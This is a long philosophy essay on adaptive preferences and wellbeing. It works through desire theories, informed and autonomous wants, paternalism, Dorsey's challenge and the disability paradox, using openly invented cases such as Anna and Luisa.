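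But it isn't clear how to stop this kind of reasoning from leading to the desire machine. Suppose you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each life is better by the standard of the desire it would satisfy, so we might break the tie by choosing woodworking, because that desire is much easier to satisfy. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire would be for things that have already happened.

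Desire theorists could approve only those changes that make a person's current desires more coherent. Entering the machine would change her desires too much to qualify. But one common rule of coherence is that you shouldn't desire what you know is impossible, so Anna's adaptation might qualify. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, though there is nothing wrong with having outgrown those. Coherence could also show at most that it is irrational to *enter* the machine, since someone who had lived in it from the start would still score very well.

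### Wants that grow with a society

Jon Elster raised the same problem about the Industrial Revolution. He asked how we should judge it if it improved people's standard of living but increased their wants even faster.

Suppose a villager has wants with a total strength of 10, all of them satisfied, so he scores 10. His grandson moves to a factory town and has wants with a total strength of 25. The grandson satisfies wants with a strength of 16 but not the remaining 9, so he scores 16 − 9 = 7. If we judge each man by his own wants, the villager is better off.

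But the grandson wouldn't go back. Suppose village life would satisfy 10 of his 25 wants. By his own wants it would score 10 − 15 = −5, far worse than the town. So he would turn down his grandfather's life even though his grandfather got more out of it.

Elster thought the villager might be content only because he was resigned, so he did not conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Such contentment can feel just like that of people who have what they freely want, but Elster thought we should treat it differently because of where it came from. Some desire theorists do this by counting only informed or autonomous wants. The example is awkward for anyone who hopes that totals will solve the problem of adaptation, because the total here is higher in the life with smaller wants, whereas Anna's was higher in the life with bigger ones.

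### Giving several selves a say

We can take more than one set of wants into account. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests thinking of a person as a collective of her past, present and future selves. On this view, the present self is in charge but will soon hand over to the next one, so it should consider the other selves' values, though it may be allowed to give its own a bit more weight.

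Imagine that Anna gets the offer of a college place at forty, and that she would eventually want a nurse's life as much as if she had trained when she was young:

| | Stay on the farm | Train as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Her past self, at sixteen | 2 | 8 |
| Her present self, at forty | 7 | 1 |
| Her future self in that life | 7 | 9 |
| Average, with equal weights | 5.3 | 6 |
| Average, if her present self counts double | 5.75 | 4.75 |

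She should go to college if the weights are equal, but stay where she is if her present self gets more than about a third extra weight. So giving her present self "a bit more weight" could decide the matter, and it is hard to see how we could determine exactly how much is right.

It is also hard to know how a future self would feel. Anna can tell what she wants now and may remember what she wanted at sixteen, but she has to guess how much she would enjoy being a nurse at fifty. If she has adapted, she will probably guess too low, because she thinks hospitals are gloomy.

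Rosa Terlazzo avoids some of these problems by arguing that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person to acquire yet good for her to satisfy once she has it. When Anna was sixteen, she would have done better to become someone who loved nursing than someone who loved farming (9 against 7). But at forty she loves farming, and a fair milk price is now better for her than a job in a hospital (7 against 1). Terlazzo thinks this can be true whether wellbeing depends on a person's attitudes, on objective goods or on both.

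This seems right for policy, since the council can help Anna get a fair price for her milk and still fund the bus to the college. But Terlazzo's distinction doesn't settle how to compare the scores of 9 and 7, and her verdict about acquiring the preference depends on that comparison.

### Sequences of accepted improvements

Economists face a version of this problem. If what people want depends on what they have, then judging an economy by their wants means using a standard that changes with the economy. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, thinks this is why economists have clung to the assumption that preferences are fixed. He tries to do without that assumption, and without adding up the strengths of anyone's wants.

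Von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive preferences" in his own sense, roughly that people value their present situation more highly than they would from a different one. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers give coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let the students trade. The owners typically ask much more for a mug than the others will pay. Von Weizsäcker counts this as adaptive, although the lack of an option doesn't explain the difference.

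His formal definition compares *baskets*, which are combinations of goods that a person might consume. If someone lives with basket x for long enough, her preferences settle into a stable pattern, which we can call her x-preferences. Preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

if she prefers y to x with her x-preferences, then she also prefers y to x with her y-preferences.

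In other words, if she would welcome a move, she won't want to reverse it once she has got used to the result.

An *improvement sequence* is a series of baskets of goods in which a person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences she formed while living with the earlier one. Von Weizsäcker shows that, within his model, preferences are adaptive if and only if no such sequence leads back to its starting basket.

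He illustrates the opposite case with a piano. Suppose he owns one and would sell it for €500, but wants it more once it has gone. He sells it, misses it and buys it back for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. He has welcomed every step but ended up where he began. Elster's man who longs for Paris in London and for London in Paris has the same problem, and he also loses money on fares.

Adaptive preferences rule out a loop between two baskets. If Anna welcomes the move from x to y, then by definition she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y, so she won't welcome a move back.

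Longer loops are harder to rule out. Imagine that Anna can work on a farm, in a shop or at a clinic, and that her ranking depends on which job she is used to:

- on the farm, she ranks the shop first, the farm second and the clinic third;
- in the shop, she ranks the clinic first, the shop second and the farm third;
- at the clinic, she ranks the farm first, the clinic second and the shop third.

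She welcomes the move from farm to shop, then from shop to clinic, then from clinic to farm. After each move she prefers her new job to the one she just left, so her preferences fit the definition, but she ends up back at the farm. The theorem therefore needs further conditions. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, lists continuity, non-satiation (roughly, that people always want more of something) and a technical condition called regularity. These conditions suit goods that people can buy in slightly larger or smaller amounts, but they are much less natural for careers and marriages, where people often have to choose one option or another.

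When the conditions hold, we get a single ranking of baskets that doesn't depend on where a person starts. One basket ranks above another if she could move to it from the other through a series of steps, each of which she would welcome at the time. Anna might refuse to leave the farm for a hospital job but agree to help at the village clinic one morning a week. She might then come to enjoy it, take on two days and eventually apply to train. The hospital would then rank above the farm, even though she would have rejected it at the start.

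This is an attractive way to respect people's actual preferences without treating them as final. It also suggests a practical policy of offering people small steps to try. But the ranking matters for wellbeing only if we accept what von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom, that people prefer a path of improvements to staying put, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. Some people would rather stay put because they can see where a series of welcome steps might lead. For that reason, a father may keep his daughter out of a city school, or a man may refuse his first cigarette.

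Where people end up can also depend on where they start. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that someone may then settle on a basket that is better than anything close to it but not the best she could have reached. This fairly describes Anna if she is happy on the farm, would dislike every small change and would have loved nursing.

He also argues that markets are good at getting people past this sort of obstacle. An entrepreneur can introduce something most people would have voted against but may later be glad to have. But their approval is weak evidence that it was an improvement, because people with adaptive preferences tend to approve of whatever they are used to.

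His evidence that preferences are adaptive in general is mostly indirect. People with the opposite pattern would keep losing money, as with the piano, so he expects them to learn or to disappear. He also treats the success of Western societies over several centuries as "proof" (the quotation marks are his). We learn little from either argument about people with few options, who may never get the chance to take a first step. If no clinic will take Anna for even one morning a week, it doesn't matter how many further steps she would have welcomed.

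## Counting only informed or autonomous wants

Luisa is thirty-five, sells vegetables at a market and can't read. When she was a girl, her village school took only boys, and she has never wanted any schooling. An evening class for women now meets ten minutes from her house, but she would rather spend the time at her stall. She has a good spot at the market, peace at home and no teacher bothering her, which is most of what she wants.

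A desire theorist who counts Luisa's actual wants will conclude that she is better off staying away from the class. Many desire theorists try to avoid that conclusion by filtering people's wants before counting them. Some count the wants people would have if they knew more. Others leave out wants that came about in the wrong way, or that people would disown if they thought about them.

Luisa is a harder test for these filters than Anna. We can at least point to a wish that Anna lost, since she once wanted to be a nurse, but Luisa never had such a wish.

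### Information

Luisa may be uninterested in the class because she knows little about it. Perhaps she thinks that adults can't learn to read, or doesn't realise that a wholesaler has cheated her for years because she can't check his bills. If she learned the truth, she might want to go.

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this thought into a test of whether a desire is rational. He imagined a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person thinks repeatedly and vividly about all the relevant facts available to her, without praise, threats or offers of reward. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, so the test can add wants as well as remove them.

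It can also give odd results. A woman who pictured her guests' digestion vividly enough might stop wanting to give dinner parties, but that wouldn't show that the parties had been bad for her. And if Luisa's parents had taught her to dread classrooms so early that learning the facts couldn't lessen her dread, her wish to avoid them would count as rational.

Peter Railton asks instead what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as she actually is. In his example, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of him who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him.

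The change helps with Luisa, because a woman who already knew everything would gain nothing from an evening class and wouldn't want to attend one, but she could still want Luisa to attend. Fumagalli notes that even leading critics of such theories regard this version as an improvement.

Don Loeb and Connie Rosati still doubt that we should defer to the informed adviser. Loeb thinks she would differ so much from the real person that it is hard to see how her wishes could be relevant, and Rosati adds that the real person might not accept her authority. Luisa could reasonably ask why the tastes of someone who has read every book should settle what is good for her. One adviser may not even be able to know everything she would need to. People who can read can't help reading a shop sign when they look at it, so they may be unable to properly imagine Luisa's life.

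Fumagalli agrees that full information is too much to ask. His own theory requires only accurate information, some care and reasonably consistent preferences. (Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for instance, should prefer tea to water.) How much a person needs to know can vary with the choice she faces. Fumagalli argues that satisfying preferences that meet these requirements tends to serve people's own goals better than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones.

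This is a sensible standard for someone choosing a pension, but it may not exclude Luisa's preference. Fumagalli mentions adaptation among the reasons critics give for not counting actual preferences, but the five objections he answers concern other problems, such as whether economists can work out what people's informed preferences are. He thinks they often can, and one of his examples is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It deals with people whose choices vary with irrelevant circumstances, such as the order of dishes on a menu. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the method doesn't rank them unless we can show that she misunderstood her options.

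Luisa consistently turns down the class, whether it is Monday or Friday and whether her sister or the teacher invites her. Suppose she also knows what it offers. By this method, staying away is better for her. The method works well for people who waver, but a lifelong preference may be extremely steady.

Anita Superson, in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), argues that tests of this kind fail to exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires. A woman can meet the tests' requirements, such as full information and freedom from psychosis, and still have a deformed desire. Suppose Luisa knows exactly what reading would do for her income and her health. She still thinks that a woman's time belongs to her family and that spending it on her own mind would be selfish, and telling her more about the class won't change that.

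Superson therefore adds a test inspired by Kant. She argues that the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt it. Luisa's wish to avoid the class would probably fail this test if it depends on thinking that her brothers' minds matter more than hers. Anna's preference for farming would pass, because she never thought she was worth less than anyone else.

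The extra test seems to get both cases right, but a desire theorist may not be entitled to use it. People's equal worth is a value, not a fact about evening classes that Luisa happens to have missed, and it would apply to her whether or not she cared about it. Sarch, whom Fumagalli quotes, makes the related point that a full-information theory is not very informative if the information includes the true theory of wellbeing. So a desire theorist may have to count Luisa's preference unless the information includes values, and including them means relying partly on an objective standard.

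This matters less if ordinary facts are usually enough to change people's minds. They may have been enough for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who demanded clean water after a government programme taught them about health.

### History

Some philosophers look at where a want came from instead of what the person knows. The two approaches can give different results for the same want. Taylor, in *Informed Consent Autonomy False Beliefs and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance and false beliefs don't make a person's decisions any less autonomous. A patient who picks the wrong treatment because of a misprint in a leaflet has still decided for herself. Luisa might know all about the class and still not have decided for herself, if other people shaped her preference in the wrong way.

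Elster wanted to separate autonomous wants from the rest, but he had no full definition of autonomy and worked mainly by ruling out wants with suspicious origins, such as sour grapes. This method would not rule out Luisa's preference, because sour grapes relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach, and Luisa never wanted to go to school.

L. W. Sumner holds that a person is well off if she is satisfied with her life. This isn't strictly a desire theory, but it faces the same problem with people who have learned to be content with little. He therefore counts a person's satisfaction only if it is informed and autonomous. He would take Luisa's word for how her life is going unless there was reason to doubt that she was judging it by her own standards, and the boys-only school looks like such a reason.

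Both philosophers need to say which causes make a want less autonomous, since everyone's wants have external causes. Colburn's answer is covert influence, where the true explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person. This fits the fox, who could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so because he couldn't reach them.

But covert influences can be harmless. A boy who is hopeless at football might come to love chess because he wants to stop feeling bad about football. This might work only because he doesn't notice that wish. If he then enjoys chess for forty years, it would be absurd to leave it out when we add up what has made his life good.

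Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. He suspects Colburn of confusing the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it, and points out that what first produced a preference may not be what sustains it. The chess player, for example, started because he was ashamed of his football, but he now plays because chess is a good game.

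Colburn's filter may also accept preferences it should exclude. Luisa knows that the school took only boys, and she correctly explains why she never wanted to go: "It wasn't for girls, so I never thought about it." Since nothing is hidden from her, her preference passes the filter. On this view, a village could make women's preferences more autonomous by excluding girls openly, which would be strange.

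Enoch argues that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it in the appropriate way. If the fox's grapes are simply too high, nobody has wronged him. His new distaste for them may be irrational, but that gives us no reason to say it is not autonomous. But if he was entitled to some grapes within his reach, and Aesop moved them for the sake of the story, Enoch thinks the fox's distaste would not be autonomous.

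The words "in the appropriate way" matter because Enoch thinks an injustice can cause a preference without making it less autonomous. For example, a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with a piano and not much else, and she comes to love playing. She might never have touched a piano otherwise, but Enoch doesn't think this makes her love of it less autonomous. He can't say exactly why, and relies on our recognising such cases when we see them. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and that a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in producing it.

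A school that shuts out girls wrongs them, so Luisa's preference fails Enoch's test. Suppose a woman in the next valley never wanted schooling because a flood destroyed the only school and nobody could afford to rebuild it. Her preference passes the test, unless something else is wrong with it. Yet she has the same wants as Luisa and is just as easy to cheat. It is hard to believe that missing school is worse for Luisa's wellbeing merely because somebody was to blame for it.

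Enoch need not say that it is, because he is mainly interested in when consent counts. He doubts that preference theorists of wellbeing have any good reason to discount wants because of their history. If preferences are like itches, their origin doesn't matter, since an itch gives you a reason to scratch no matter what caused it. If they are more like judgements about what is worth having, their origin may matter, but then he wonders why we shouldn't just ask what *is* worth having. His own view is that being the author of one's life is good for a person, other things being equal. He would say that Luisa's choice to stay at her stall doesn't give her this, though it may give her many other things. He seems to me right that she lacks this one good, but it belongs on an objective list and doesn't help desire theorists decide which wants to count.

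Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers counterexamples to Enoch's test. In one, a gay man in a homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat homophobia alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over time their shared work becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. Oppression produced his new preference by closing off the option he used to prefer, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the new preference nonautonomous. In another, a society disciplines girls when they are cruel or selfish and lets boys do as they like, because people there think only men have an innate moral sense. The women come to value the limits they grew up with and end up with better values than the men.

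Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's test is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and reward men for pursuing their own interests, and both might come to want the roles they get. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether those wants are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether the wants are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive. The problem doesn't arise for Luisa, since we can see, without first judging her wants, that the school treated girls unjustly. Enoch expects that we can usually rely on clear injustices like this.

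Pettigrew suggests in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that what matters is how the injustice produced the preference. His example is Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay attention to what parenting involves. Holt starts to see games that once looked dull as a way of forming a bond, and comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective. Paying attention to something leaves people room to make up their own minds about it. They have much less room if others will punish them for the wrong preference, or if they have only ever heard one view.

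So we would need to know more about Luisa. If her father punished girls who asked about lessons, or if nobody ever suggested to her that women could study, she had little chance to make up her own mind. But if she had to start work at the market at nine and came to love it by paying attention to it, that love could be as much her own as Holt's love of parenting. It still wouldn't tell us much about schooling, because Luisa has known only one of the two lives she is comparing, whereas Holt had also lived without a child.

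### Endorsement

One way to rescue Colburn's filter is to add what Bruckner calls a repudiation condition. Presumably, a covertly formed preference would then be defective only if the person would reject it on learning where it came from. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The chess player's preference would no longer count as defective, but the filter would then depend mostly on the person's own verdict.

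Bruckner had already proposed a test of that kind when he defended adaptive preferences. He argued that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection. He now says that she should reflect on how she came to have the preference as well as on what she prefers.

This handles easy cases well. The chess player hears about his childhood shame and still wants to play. Another man discovers that he began to like expensive watches only to impress a boss he despised, and he loses interest in them. No outsider has to decide which tastes are respectable in either case.

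Suppose someone explains to Luisa that the school's exclusion of girls is why she never wanted schooling. She might be furious and sign up. But she might also say that the school was right to keep girls out, because learning makes women vain. She has then reflected on her preference and its origin, and she approves of both.

But her standards may have adapted too. Pettigrew describes how this could happen to a gay man in a strict religious community. He first comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men aren't open to him. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone who wants women, then to prefer having *that* preference, and so on. When he reflects, he finds no conflict, because each preference supports the one below it. Enoch thinks such complete harmony may just show how deep the oppression goes.

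We could require better reflection. But if Luisa has to know what educated women's lives are like, we are filtering by information again, and if she has to judge by standards that injustice did not shape, we are filtering by history and must check where those standards came from. Enoch allows that people can make a nonautonomous preference their own, perhaps by recognising what was wrong with its origin and endorsing it anyway. But he thinks the motives behind the endorsement must be free of the same defect, so we have to ask about their history too, even though everyone eventually has to judge by some standards they didn't choose.

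The endorsement test is therefore more useful when people fail it than when they pass. If Luisa disowns her preference once she learns how she formed it, we have good reason to discount it. But if she stands by it, we can't tell whether it suits her, because her standards may have adapted too.

### Wants that nobody can filter in

Filtering by history or endorsement has another limit, which is that it only removes wants. Give Luisa's good pitch a strength of 4, peace at home 3 and avoiding the class 2. Suppose that an informed Luisa would want to attend with a strength of 6:

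| Which wants we count | Luisa's score if she stays away |
|---|---|
| All her actual wants | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 |
| Her actual wants, except avoiding the class | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| The wants she would have if informed | 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 |

Leaving out Luisa's wish to avoid the class lowers her score from 9 to 7, but leaving out an equally strong liking for card games would lower it by the same amount. The score of 7 doesn't reflect the fact that she can't read. The informed score does, but only because we assumed that information would make her want to learn. In the version where she knows the facts and thinks study is selfish, her score goes back to 9.

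A theorist could add the wants that Luisa would have had with a better history, but there are many better histories. If the school had admitted her, she might have wanted to be a teacher. If her parents had also moved to the city, she might have wanted to be an actress, and we would have to count her as frustrated because she isn't one. To choose between these histories, we would need to decide which opportunities a person ought to have, and that would be an objective standard again.

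Lemaire objects to idealising altogether, and would neither strike out Luisa's wish to avoid the class nor write in a wish to attend it.

### Overriding people for their own good

The council might decide that an informed Luisa would want to read, and make the class compulsory for women who never went to school. If she protested, an official could tell her that she was only getting what she really wants.

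Qizilbash (2009), in *Well-Being, Preference Formation and the Danger of Paternalism*, connects this danger with attempts to deal with adaptation. Theorists sometimes respond to adapted desires by setting stricter requirements for which desires count, and this increases the worry that governments adopting the theory will override what people actually want. Qizilbash notes that Sen and Cass Sunstein appeal to democratic deliberation instead. Public discussion is gentler than a compulsory class, but it would help Luisa only if women spoke at the meetings and some of them had come to want something different.

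Defenders of filters can reply that a low opinion of someone's wants doesn't justify overruling that person. The council can believe Luisa would be better off in the class and still leave the decision to her.

Enoch explains why by separating two values that are both called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word about one's own life, and *nonalienation* is living by commitments that are really one's own. Luisa's preference may fall short on nonalienation, but forcing her into the class would still violate her sovereignty. There are also practical reasons not to force her. Interventions tend to be costly and only partly effective, and officials will find it hard to tell whose preferences injustice has shaped. Luisa may be staying away because her husband would make trouble if she went, in which case the council could be taking away her best option.

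Still, Enoch doesn't think that this makes the filters harmless. We normally leave people alone partly so that they can live by their own commitments, and he thinks this reason weakens or disappears if injustice caused the commitment. That doesn't itself give us a reason to interfere, but it weakens the case against interfering when we have other good reasons to. He accepts that this conclusion is dangerous, but supports it with the example of helping a friend with an ill-conceived project. You normally have some reason to help because it is his project, but that reason is weaker if he wants to pursue it only because of how others have wronged him.

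Discounting people's wants can also harm them even if nobody coerces them. Khader argues that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy is especially likely to make others discount deprived people's perspectives. A development worker who has decided that Luisa's preferences aren't her own may not ask why she never comes to the class, and so never learn that it meets at the hour when she sells most of her vegetables.

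Enoch argues that calling a preference nonautonomous doesn't insult the person who holds it, because the fault lies with the injustice. On his view, the state failed Luisa long before anyone offered her an evening class. It can act on that judgement by making sure that the village school admits girls, without correcting her wants.

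## Whether adaptation is the fault, with disability as the test

Luisa's preference looked suspect because she formed it in a village whose school took only boys. Dorsey thinks this way of putting the problem misleads philosophers, who often treat adaptive preferences as a reason to adjust their theories of wellbeing, morality or justice. He takes no stand on whether the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

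Everyone's wants depend on circumstances. A boy who grows up beside a lake wants to sail, and nobody distrusts his wish because he would have wanted to ski if he had grown up in the mountains. The lake gave him something to want, while the school rule took something away from Luisa, but it isn't obvious why that should count against her preference, particularly as the boy also lacked an option, having no mountains to ski in.

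Many preferences shaped by limits also seem healthy. A trumpet player who can't get into an orchestra might take a teaching job and come to prefer it. A man with diabetes who has to stop eating cake might find it sickly a year later. Both preferences are adaptive on the availability definition, but few people would try to talk either man out of his preference.

### Dorsey's two tests

Dorsey sets two tests for any explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences. It must show why they are problematic and why it matters that they are adaptive. He considers five explanations and thinks none passes both tests.

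We can test whether adaptation matters by comparing Luisa with someone who has the same want but did not adapt. Carmen grew up in a village where the school welcomed girls, but lessons bored her and she left before she could read. She now turns down the evening class, as Luisa does.

If Luisa's preference is problematic because reading is objectively good for people, then Carmen's is problematic for the same reason, although no missing option explains hers. This account does identify a fault, but the fault is in what both women prefer, and it makes no difference that Luisa adapted.

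Suppose instead that the problem is a lack of autonomy. People can lose autonomy without losing any options, as Carmen would have if an overbearing aunt had drilled her into despising books. They can also adapt autonomously, as the trumpet player could have by knowingly deciding to learn to love teaching. Even if unnoticed adaptation always made people less autonomous, the fault would be the lack of autonomy, and adaptation would be one of its several causes.

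*Status quo bias*, the tendency to favour what one has because one has it, doesn't seem to identify what is wrong with adaptation either. People who have adapted do often favour what they have, but so do the students who won't sell their coffee mugs, even though they are free to trade. Nor is the bias always a mistake. A father can prefer his own child's drawings to better ones by the child next door without misjudging their quality.

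Calling adaptation bad in itself would make it matter, but gives no reason to think it is bad. It also implies that something bad has happened when a man loses his taste for cake.

Khader's definition requires both a conflict with basic flourishing and bad conditions. The rich smoker's habit harms him although he isn't deprived, so bad conditions aren't needed to explain the harm. Someone like Anna, who is happy with her cows, lives in bad conditions, but her preference doesn't conflict with basic flourishing. The conflict with flourishing seems to explain why a preference is bad for the person, and the bad conditions seem to explain why somebody may owe her help, while adaptation explains neither.

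Khader can fairly reply that a definition can help development workers decide which preferences to ask about even if it doesn't identify one fault they all share. The argument is a bigger problem for people who want to use adaptation to refute a theory of wellbeing. If reading is good for Luisa whether or not she wants it, then Carmen's case is already a problem for desire theories.

### A mistake in reasoning

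In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari (2020) tries to meet Dorsey's challenge. He agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic and argues that those involve a peculiar error in reasoning.

Eftekhari borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between judging an option in a particular respect, such as cost or comfort, and judging overall what to do. He thinks an option's unavailability can properly affect the overall judgement, as one consideration among others. Some people may still reasonably pursue a hopeless goal because giving it up would betray what they care about most. But he thinks unavailability is the wrong sort of reason for changing a judgement about what the option is like.

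He illustrates this with two cars. A commuter with a long drive cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If the commuter can't get the efficient car, he can sensibly buy the elegant one. But he has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency never mattered much, because his drive is just as long as before.

Anna could make either kind of change. She would be reasoning well if she thought, "I can't get to the college, so I had better make a go of the farm." But she would be reasoning badly if she concluded from the same fact that hospitals are gloomy, since her distance from the college has no bearing on what hospitals are like.

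This explanation answers Dorsey better than the others. It identifies what has gone wrong, and Anna's bad reasoning is about the missing option itself. A follower of Dorsey could still reply that the mistake is general. If Anna decided that hospitals were gloomy because she disliked the neighbour who recommended nursing, she would be reasoning just as badly, even though no option was missing. That seems right, but Eftekhari still has a good explanation of why sour grapes in particular make us suspicious.

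His account doesn't cover some cases we might hope it would. Luisa had no earlier opinion of schooling to revise, and the man with diabetes stopped liking cake because his palate changed, not because he reasoned his way out of it. The error also doesn't show that a person is badly off. Anna may have a good life, as she believes, even if she is wrong about hospitals.

### Adaptation as a warning sign

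Dorsey uses "adaptive preference intuition" for the thought that if a preference is adaptive, we have reason to believe it is problematic. This could be true even if adaptation never makes a preference problematic, because adaptation could still be a sign of whatever does. Doctors are right to look for a rash when checking for measles, for example, though the rash isn't what makes measles dangerous.

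Suppose 200 women have turned down the evening class. Half, like Carmen, had a school they could go to, and half, like Luisa, did not. After a month's trial, 10 women in Carmen's group and 60 in Luisa's would want to carry on. If we know only that a woman said no, the chance that she would like the class is 70 in 200, or 35%. If we also learn that her school shut girls out, the chance rises to 60%.

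Her history makes it more likely that she said no without having had a chance to find out whether reading would be good for her, though it doesn't make reading any better for her. So the council has a reason to offer her a free trial, and that reason doesn't apply in Carmen's case. Dorsey could agree with this.

The argument depends on invented figures. In the case of diabetes and cake, the two groups might hardly differ. The history also stops being useful once we have better evidence. If Luisa goes for a month and hates it, the boys-only school no longer gives us reason to think she would like it.

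Almost everybody agrees about what Luisa is missing, because almost everybody thinks it is good to be able to read. Disability is a harder test because people disagree about whether a deaf person who is glad to be deaf is missing anything that matters, and they appeal to adaptation to settle it.

### Barnes on contented disabled people

Begon describes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no worse than other people do, and sometimes better. Many non-disabled people find this puzzling and call it the "disability paradox", because they regard becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them.

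The phrase "disability paradox" comes from Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999), who held open-ended interviews with 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox*. Many of the people who were doing well talked about a balance between body, mind and spirit and about their relationships with others. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Nearly half did not, so the paradox is that many disabled people say they live well, which is a weaker claim than that disability makes no difference.

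The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes believes disabled people who say their lives go well. In her book *The Minority Body*, she defends a *mere-difference* view of physical disability, which holds that being disabled makes a person's body unusual but does not in itself make their life worse. The opposing *bad-difference* view holds that disability would tend to make people worse off even in a society that had no prejudice against disabled people and gave them every accommodation they needed.

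According to Begon's review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), Barnes accepts that disability may be bad for some part of a person's life or for some period of it, and perhaps always is. A deaf woman can't hear music, for example, but she may enjoy sign language and a close deaf community that she would otherwise never have joined. Barnes thinks that whether disability is good or bad for someone overall depends on what else is in the person's life.

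Much of her evidence is what disabled people say, so she has to address the suggestion that their preferences are merely adaptive. She uses the model she finds in Sen and Nussbaum, on which an adaptive preference is a preference for something worse than the alternatives, formed in response to limited options. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo's review of *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out her three replies.

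Her most important reply is that the charge assumes what it needs to prove. To call a blind man's contentment adaptive in this sense, we must already think that blindness is worse than sight, which is what he and his critics disagree about. We can't discredit his testimony by assuming that blindness is bad and then use that dismissal to conclude that blindness is bad.

She also replies that the charge would apply to far too many people. Everyone's body limits what they can do. Men can't give birth, and gay people can't have a biological child with their partner, yet we don't dismiss a man who says he is happy to be a man. Finally, she thinks that dismissing what disabled people say is often a *testimonial injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people too little credence out of prejudice. Most people once thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being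 straight.

On the availability definition, calling the blind man's preference adaptive neither insults him nor counts against the preference. Anyone who thinks he is badly off still has to argue that blindness is bad, because the fact that he has adapted doesn't show that it is. Dorsey's general point seems strongest to me here.

### Replies to Barnes

Campbell and Stramondo agree that critics can't just assume disabled people's preferences are adaptive. But they worry that, by the same reasoning, Barnes can't assume the preferences are *not* adaptive, since that seems to take for granted that disability isn't worse. Perhaps neither side can use disabled people's testimony.

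That conclusion would be strange, because we normally believe people about their own lives unless we have a reason not to, without first asking for proof that their preferences are sound. So the blind man's word should count for something from the start, and how much depends on what he is claiming.

If Anita, a woman who has always been deaf, says she is happy and values being deaf, Marsh (2019) thinks in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* that it would be unreasonable and even unjust not to believe her. It is different if she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, because she has never been one. Similarly, Marsh feels sure he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he admits that he probably doesn't know. A hearing man who says deafness would have ruined his life is in no better position to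 know than Anita.

One person's experience gives even less support to claims about disabled people in general, partly because disabled people disagree. The activist Harriet McBryde Johnson wrote that those disabled later in life accept constraints and "build rich and satisfying lives within them". But Marsh also quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily and who says she hates her disability, though not her life. Even a small unhappy minority would lower the average. If 90 of 100 disabled people were at 7 out of 10, the same as everybody else, and the other 10 were at 3, the average would be 6.6.

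Lower average wellbeing among disabled people wouldn't refute Barnes's view that disability itself is neutral, however. Campbell and Stramondo think disabled people would probably have lower wellbeing on average even in a fair society, because becoming disabled is often hard, some conditions keep getting worse and a few involve terrible suffering, but they think this is compatible with her view.

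Marsh finds the argument about men and gay people less convincing. Someone who distrusts the blind man's contentment doesn't think that being male or gay is bad, so she won't apply her reasoning to them. She can't expect to persuade the blind man, but her private belief could still be reasonable. Marsh adds that Barnes has a similar problem. Barnes argues that we should trust minorities more because we have often been wrong about them, but a hermit with no wish for human company could make the same argument, and many people would still think he was missing something.

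Marsh ultimately sides with trusting disabled people's contentment. If ordinary psychology can make millions of disabled people content with a bad life, it can do the same to everyone else. Non-disabled people also get used to their disappointments and fail to notice small daily miseries, so it is inconsistent for them to doubt a blind man's contentment on these grounds but not their own.

Begon's main objection is that Barnes draws conclusions about disability as a whole while admitting that some particular disabilities are bad in themselves. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon separates conditions such as deafness, blindness and dwarfism, which she thinks cost people important opportunities mainly because of how others treat them, from conditions such as chronic pain, which she thinks would do so in any society. Where a condition falls can depend on the help available. A woman who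 can't walk lacks mobility until she gets a wheelchair, and then the main obstacle may be the steps outside the library.

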